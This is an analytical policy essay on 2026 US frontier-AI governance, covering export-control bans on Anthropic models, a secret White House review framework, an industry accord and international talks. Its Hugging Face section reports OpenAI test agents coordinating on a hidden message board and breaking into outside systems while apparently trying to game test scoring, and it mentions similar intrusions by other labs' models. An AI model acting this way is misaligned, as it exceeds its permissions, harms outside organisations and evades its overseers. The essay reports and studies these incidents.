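On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the company as saying it therefore had to "abruptly disable" both models for every customer.

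The department used export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Americans also lost access to Anthropic's product, presumably because the company could not check every user's nationality quickly enough to keep serving them. The department had used the same body of law in 2022 to keep advanced chips from China.

Officials were apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards forbid. They believed it could give people outside the approved group access to Fable's hacking skills. According to an official in an Axios report cited by Transformer, the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. The official said Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

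On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that officials approved these first users one by one. Sam Altman called the restricted release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that the Commerce Department, also on 26 June, cleared Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. By 8 July the administration had permitted OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

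Less than six weeks after disclaiming any power to license models, the government had removed two from the market and decided when a third could go on general sale. Transformer argues that a government should be able to stop a truly dangerous model, but objects that officials acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had begun to depend on the product. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

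The government's motives are harder to judge because of its dispute with Anthropic. Since February the Defense Department had been fighting the company in court and trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer could not tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the fear was real, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and faced similar limits. But Anthropic got an order rather than a request, which may reflect the dispute or only that the company had already refused a request.

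### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, while officials were deciding who could use finished models, OpenAI agents running on an unfinished one broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers later traced the attack back to early May. Agents struggling with their tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial solutions and divided up the work.

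METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and apparently not to harm Hugging Face. This is only partly reassuring, because it means that agents can carry out a large break-in when they are just trying to do well on a test.

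Other companies had similar trouble. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta disclosed that one of its models had got into an outside service after a contractor misconfigured a test environment.

Executive Order 14409 was of little use here. Its review starts when a developer volunteers a model shortly before release, but these agents had been coordinating for about two months during a company's tests. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, which is useful against criminals but would be hard to apply to a company whose agents broke in without being asked to.

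California responded by suing on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation already had some support. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

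If that report is right, people at OpenAI knew of a danger while Washington was arguing over 90 days or 30, and no federal rule required them to tell anyone. This is the most damaging evidence against a plan to respond when needed. Officials could react to Mythos because Anthropic announced what it could do, but they couldn't react to OpenAI's message board until they knew it existed. Biden's order might have helped a little, but it did not specifically require developers to report accidents.

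### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, and the next day it went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. It did not publish the framework. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not.

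Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private, must have state-of-the-art abilities and must pose a national security risk (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework reportedly does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access.

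The limit on employee use could set a company back by more than the length of the review, because a company that can't use its best model for a month may also lose some of the research the model would have done. How much it loses depends on whether "limited" means a short list of staff or nearly everyone. The limit also has a safety benefit, because many proposals for AI rules don't cover a company's own use of unreleased models.

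Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Reviewers then see a model closer to what customers will get, but the reviews don't cover the period of training and testing in which the Hugging Face attack began.

The framework excludes open models, including the Chinese models that were closest to the American frontier. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that it was "never going to be the right tool" for them, and he is right that a Chinese company would have little reason to volunteer. Still, the review can delay the best American models but not their Chinese competitors, which is awkward for an administration whose priority is keeping America's lead in AI. OpenAI had complained about the same imbalance in state laws.

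American developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid the delay, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models with government approval. Smaller companies complain that officials mostly left them out of the discussions. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) reported in September that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework, partly because secrecy gave the largest developers an advantage.

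Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If developers knew exactly how the NSA tested for hacking skills, they could train a model to fall just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which skills worried the government most. But those risks don't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote on Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) that it was unclear which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

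Conner calls the arrangement "de facto licensing", which is accurate if a developer cannot safely release a model without the government's consent. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, similarly told Yicai that once the White House decides a model is a national security risk, the company has no real room to refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, told Nolan that the administration was moving toward something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

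The evidence for this is strong for June and July, when one company lost its models after refusing a request and another then complied with a request. It is weaker for the framework, because Conner's examples all date from before August. A company may also join for its own reasons. Just Security, a legal site, notes that industries often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and a developer might value government help in finding flaws or the reputation that comes with a review.

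It is also unclear who in the government would grant or refuse consent. Yicai reported that the White House had put no single official in charge, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross shared the work with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards officials were using and why they had restricted Anthropic. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would have a civilian agency do the work in public.

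### A call to slow down and an accord

In September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis called for a coordinated slowdown. They were among the people who knew the technology best and stood to earn the most from it. Their request weakened an assumption behind the case for few rules, that government would be forcing delay on companies that wanted to go faster.

Trump declined on 13 September, citing the lead over China. Sacks thought the companies could agree among themselves to show restraint. Such an agreement would be difficult because each company would need to trust the others to keep to it, and because an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce can break American antitrust law. The government could have helped with both problems by approving an agreement and checking that the companies kept it.

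Instead it produced a list of good practices. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

- **Internal controls:** the company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that it does not hack into other systems.
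- **Internal checks:** a team confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **Outside audit:** an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- **Board oversight:** an independent committee of directors receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. On paper, the accord goes further than California's law in one respect, because that law does not require an independent audit. The promise about hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents, which nothing in the June order does.

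The accord creates no regulatory duties, however, and Trump called it "morally binding". The auditors report to the company's own board, so the government may still learn about a problem only if the company chooses to disclose it. A state might be able to sue a company for deceiving the public if it broke its promises, but enforcement this way would be slow and uncertain.

The accord is also a poor substitute for a slowdown. Basu summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord "a start". The text allows for either view, since it states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working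 with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump signed an executive order on the same day, but it dealt with terminology, making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal basis | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump ordered a voluntary review scheme | Executive Order 14409 | Yes, according to the order |
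| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | No |
| 26 June to 8 July | Officials had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted users, then allowed a broad launch | A request | In principle |
| 4 August | Officials took companies through the unpublished review framework | Executive Order 14409 | In principle |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the accord | None | Yes |

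### Quick adaptation or improvised control

Supporters of the administration can say it adapted quickly without heavy rules. It had a signed order about two months after the Mythos announcement, while Congress took eight months to pass a law after Enron's collapse. Officials met their own August deadline. When they thought Fable was dangerous, Anthropic disabled it the same evening. OpenAI waited about twelve days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, which is 4 to 7 percent of Sacks's estimate of the lead.

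They can also argue that an earlier law might have missed the danger. California had a law in force, and it did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A White House that works through requests and unpublished guidance can change its approach within days of learning something new. John Cochrane and others who distrust early rules would want a regulator to have that flexibility, but hardly this much discretion.

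That discretion makes it hard to call the response light. The administration wrote light rules, then used a power outside them to take a product away from every customer overnight, which is about as heavy as regulation gets. A developer reading the June order would have concluded that it could release a model without asking permission, and would have learned ten days later that this was wrong.

The critics' account, that officials improvised because no law was ready, better explains what happened in June. Export controls were an odd choice, because the Commerce Department could reach Anthropic's American customers only by banning its foreign ones. This suggests that it had no direct way to restrict a dangerous model at home. Biden's order, which only required reports, would not have given it one. The gap was older than the Trump administration, but the administration chose to keep it by opposing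 any new federal rulemaking body for AI in March and disclaiming licensing in June.

A law could have given officials the same power, with limits. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote by Congress to overturn the decision. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge what the jailbreak could do. This might have taken days instead of an evening, and a judge can get a technical question wrong. But Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and outsiders could have assessed whether the company's quarrel with the government had influenced the decision.

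People whose priority is keeping America's lead in AI have their own reason to prefer a law written in advance. Stratfor argues that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A foreign customer that has lost a model overnight may well hesitate to depend on an American one again. A review before release would have delayed Fable without taking away a product people were already using. The 90-day scheme that Trump refused to sign in May might therefore have hurt American competitiveness less than what his officials did in June.

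The administration's strongest work was on network defence, where it acted quickly and did not need new powers over developers. Its record on frontier models is much less convincing, and it did very little about the Hugging Face attack beyond obtaining a promise. If officials published even a rough count of the flaws their reviews had found and the number companies had patched before release, outsiders could see whether the secret process was making anyone safer.

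### What the competitive argument changed

Trump clearly stopped the order of 21 May because of the competitive argument, which he gave as his reason. That argument is very probably also why the review was cut from 90 days to 30, since he signed the shorter version less than two weeks later. Companies may also have lobbied for the shorter period for their own reasons, and both explanations could be true.

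The role of competitiveness framing in the ban on licensing is less certain. The order justifies light regulation by its effect on American leadership, but many Republicans would oppose a licensing agency even if China had no AI companies. The framing's role in the accord is also uncertain, because the administration generally prefers voluntary measures. Trump's refusal to support a slowdown is easier to attribute to the framing, since he gave America's lead as his reason, although he also thought the dangers were exaggerated.

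The competitiveness argument did not stop the Commerce Department from disabling two of the best American models on 12 June, even though its officials had strong political reasons to protect the American lead. Officials then held back a third model. In both cases they feared that people could use the models for hacking, an immediate and familiar threat to the government's own systems. The Hugging Face attack raised the less familiar problem of agents that their developer could not control, and on that problem the administration left the companies to police themselves.

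## Whether other governments loosen their rules too or agree on limits

The Trump administration defends light AI rules as a way to protect the American lead. If other governments reasoned the same way, each would loosen its rules to keep up, and all would end up with weaker protection and roughly the same ranking as before. Abiri calls this outcome mutually assured deregulation.

The European Union, the United Kingdom and China have all adjusted their AI policies since 2023, which allows a rough test of Abiri's prediction. Changes made because of threats from Washington or a fear of falling behind would support it, unlike a rule postponed because officials have not finished the technical standards.

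### The European Union

The EU has always framed its AI policy around both safety and competitiveness. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, says that the Act addresses the risks of AI and positions Europe to lead. In April 2025 the Commission turned to the second aim with its AI Continent Action Plan, which proposed up to five "gigafactories" (data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each) and a help desk for companies unsure how to comply with the Act. The plan had no legal force, so it changed none of the Act's duties.

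The legal changes came later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the EU Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments delayed some duties and left others unchanged. The new dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

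| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU's rules on frontier models are in force in December 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

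The EU also tightened the law in one respect by banning intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

The United States put pressure on the EU. In April 2025, two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the American mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to object to its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers to relax their digital rules if they wanted lower steel tariffs. He spoke a few days after the Commission had proposed the delays, so his offer can't have caused the proposal, though earlier threats might have.

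But Europeans had their own reasons for loosening the rules. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, complained about the burden of EU technology rules in a September 2024 report on competitiveness, two months before Trump won the election. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

Companies would also have had to meet the duties for high-risk AI without the technical standards meant to show them how. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for those standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard.

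The EU's choice of which duties to delay is better evidence of its motives than the timing. The duties on general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies, so Washington had most to gain from removing them, but the EU kept them and published the code of practice over the American objection. The duties it delayed also fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers. This suggests that domestic motives mattered more than American threats. But those domestic motives included rivalry, since Draghi's main worry was that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

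The strongest European evidence for Abiri's prediction is the Commission's plan to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, saying that it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and legislators. The announcement came in the same week as Vance's speech, but the Commission must have prepared it earlier.

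Critics of the Act do not think the amendments loosened it much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act excessive, describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real", and argues that the EU mainly gained time. If so, the next test will come in late 2027, when the high-risk duties are due to start and companies can ask for another delay.

### The United Kingdom

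Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the new government repeated the promise in July. In January 2025, ministers adopted a growth plan that included a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030.

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name had no legal effect, since the institute had no statutory power over developers before or after. The institute has continued to test frontier models, including Kimi K3. The change was a much greater loss for people worried about discrimination than for those worried about catastrophic risk.

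The postponed bill matters more. Later that February, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June they put it off by at least another year, saying they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The February report is the most direct evidence of American influence in any of the three cases, though it relied on unnamed sources.

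Britain had economic motives before American pressure began. The government had been elected on a promise of growth, and it adopted its AI plan a week before Trump took office. It also wanted American companies to build data centres in Britain. This makes American influence hard to separate from domestic economics, because a minister might avoid a strict law for fear of driving away an American investor, even without a threat from Washington.

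When British ministers postponed the bill, they delayed new duties for companies and did not loosen any existing ones. If rivalry has affected British policy, it has done so by preventing new rules.

### China

China requires official checks before a company can offer many AI services to the public. Under interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The authorities can keep a service that fails off the market. By the end of March 2025, the internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

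These rules coexist with the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025. Chinese officials evidently think that requiring approval before launch is compatible with rapid adoption, and the number of registered services suggests they are right, at least once the procedure has become routine.

The comparison is too favorable to China in one respect. Much of China's assessment is about politically unacceptable content, as Cochrane would expect, and a chatbot that expresses only approved opinions could still help someone break into a power station. China's guidance on dangers such as loss of control is mostly voluntary.

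China has softened its plans too. The first draft of the 2023 measures was stricter than the final version, which exempted research and products not offered to the public. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. Under the 2017 strategy, the first AI laws were expected by that year.

American deregulation does not explain this pattern well, because China softened its draft in the summer of 2023, when Washington was moving towards Biden's order. The Chinese economy was weak then, and officials were trying to reassure technology companies after several years of harsh treatment. American chip controls seem to have pushed China towards making its own chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy.

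In all three places, governments delayed or abandoned planned rules. None of them repealed a binding duty on frontier developers, which Trump did in January 2025. The evidence so far fits a weaker version of Abiri's prediction, in which rivalry makes governments slower to adopt new rules. But much of the delay was due to slow growth and unfinished paperwork.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

International summits changed more than national laws did. Participants at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit warned of catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they gave safety the same prominence as innovation and inclusion, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California later wrote some of those promises into law.

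About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at France's AI Action Summit in February 2025. The statement called for safe and trustworthy AI, but it had no warning like Bletchley's and dealt at greater length with access, jobs and energy use. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vance objected to excessive regulation, whereas a British spokesman said that the statement did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain's stated complaint was partly that the text was too weak on danger, which is overlooked when the two refusals are treated as a joint rejection of safety. A wish to please the United States may also have influenced Britain's decision.

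India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and China. The text relied on voluntary cooperation and emphasised development and wide access to AI. The same week, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

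The declarations thus gained signatories but covered catastrophe less. Rivalry between the United States and China only partly explains this. France wanted investment, and India and many poorer countries wanted a share of the technology, which a declaration about loss of control was unlikely to give them. The larger group kept one product of Bletchley, a regular scientific report on AI risks, which researchers published before both the Paris and the New Delhi meetings.

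### The United Nations and the September summit

The United States took a harder line at the United Nations than it did on summit declarations. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, which can write reports but has no power to regulate. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China voted in favour.

Trump rejected global control of AI in his speech at the UN that September. He objects to an international body with authority over American developers, but not to every international arrangement involving AI. A year earlier, he had promised the General Assembly an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons.

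The heads of two of those developers took a different view. On 23 September, Sam Altman told the Security Council that even a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable, and Dario Amodei called the pace of AI development the most important security issue in the world. *AI arms race takes centre stage* (Ghobrial, 2026) reports both speeches. The same week, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated the country's healthcare system, which gave governments a new example of a cross-border AI incident.

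President Xi visited the White House the next day. Trump posted beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. He said China held the same position, but Xi urged safeguards and human control during the visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's stance contrasted even with Xi's.

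This mismatch is a good reason to prefer written texts to one leader's account of what the other thinks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version beside the Chinese one. The two are almost identical, except that the American version uses "Super Intelligence" for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it.

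Neither text defines an incident or specifies who must answer a message and how quickly. The two armed forces had not yet concluded a memorandum on crisis communication, but agreed to do so "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

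### The November talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used "minimum" instead of "joint", and no text has been published to confirm either word. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control.

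On the same visit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or hold back AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he will accept a deal with one rival but not the authority of an international body.

The next day Bessent announced what sounded like the most important result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is quite a different limit. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first limit but might not break the second.

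Neither government included the military agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts of that meeting.

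| Result of the 2026 talks | Evidence for it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Both governments' written statements | An agenda and any power to make rules |
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments' written statements | A definition of an incident and a duty to answer |
| Memorandum on military crises (September) | A written promise to conclude one | The memorandum |
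| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remarks | Any description of the guardrails |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | A text, its scope and a way to check compliance |

### Whether rivals can agree while competing

Those who think competition blocks agreement can point out that nothing in the table would delay a model. The governments did not limit what companies may train or release, and they kept competing while they talked. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI before the Beijing summit in May.

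Each side also attributes the talks to the other's weakness. Bessent says China wants to discuss guardrails because America is ahead. In July, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026). They expected Washington to tighten its controls further, which it did in November. A government that believes its rival agreed to talks out of weakness has little reason to offer concessions.

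On the more hopeful reading, a shared danger makes narrow deals possible even between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and continued to build missiles. The hotline did not require either to give up an advantage, and both wanted to avoid an accidental war. Bessent made much the same argument in November when he said that human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

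Both readings can be right, because they apply to different agreements. Rivals can accept a limit that hardly affects their position in the race, such as a promise to call each other. So far these two have not accepted one that would slow them down, such as a joint ceiling on training or a shared period of testing before release. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent has described would fall somewhere between, since it would delay neither government but might reveal what each knows about its own models.

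Agreements that require little of states could still make more demanding ones easier to reach. As in the two-state example, a state may be careful only if it expects its rival to be careful too. Regular contact between officials who test models might strengthen that expectation, or weaken it if one side found that the other was hiding something.

The incident channel will help only if governments use it, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government also has to learn of an AI incident before it can warn anyone. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. The United States has no such federal rule for AI developers, so if the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead,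 the US government might have learned of it from the Chinese government.

The channel therefore gives the United States a reason, unrelated to slowing its companies down, to adopt a reporting rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish a sentence on military AI or name the officials who will answer the channel. Either step would have almost no effect on their countries' positions in the race, so if they took neither, that would be evidence for the pessimists' view.
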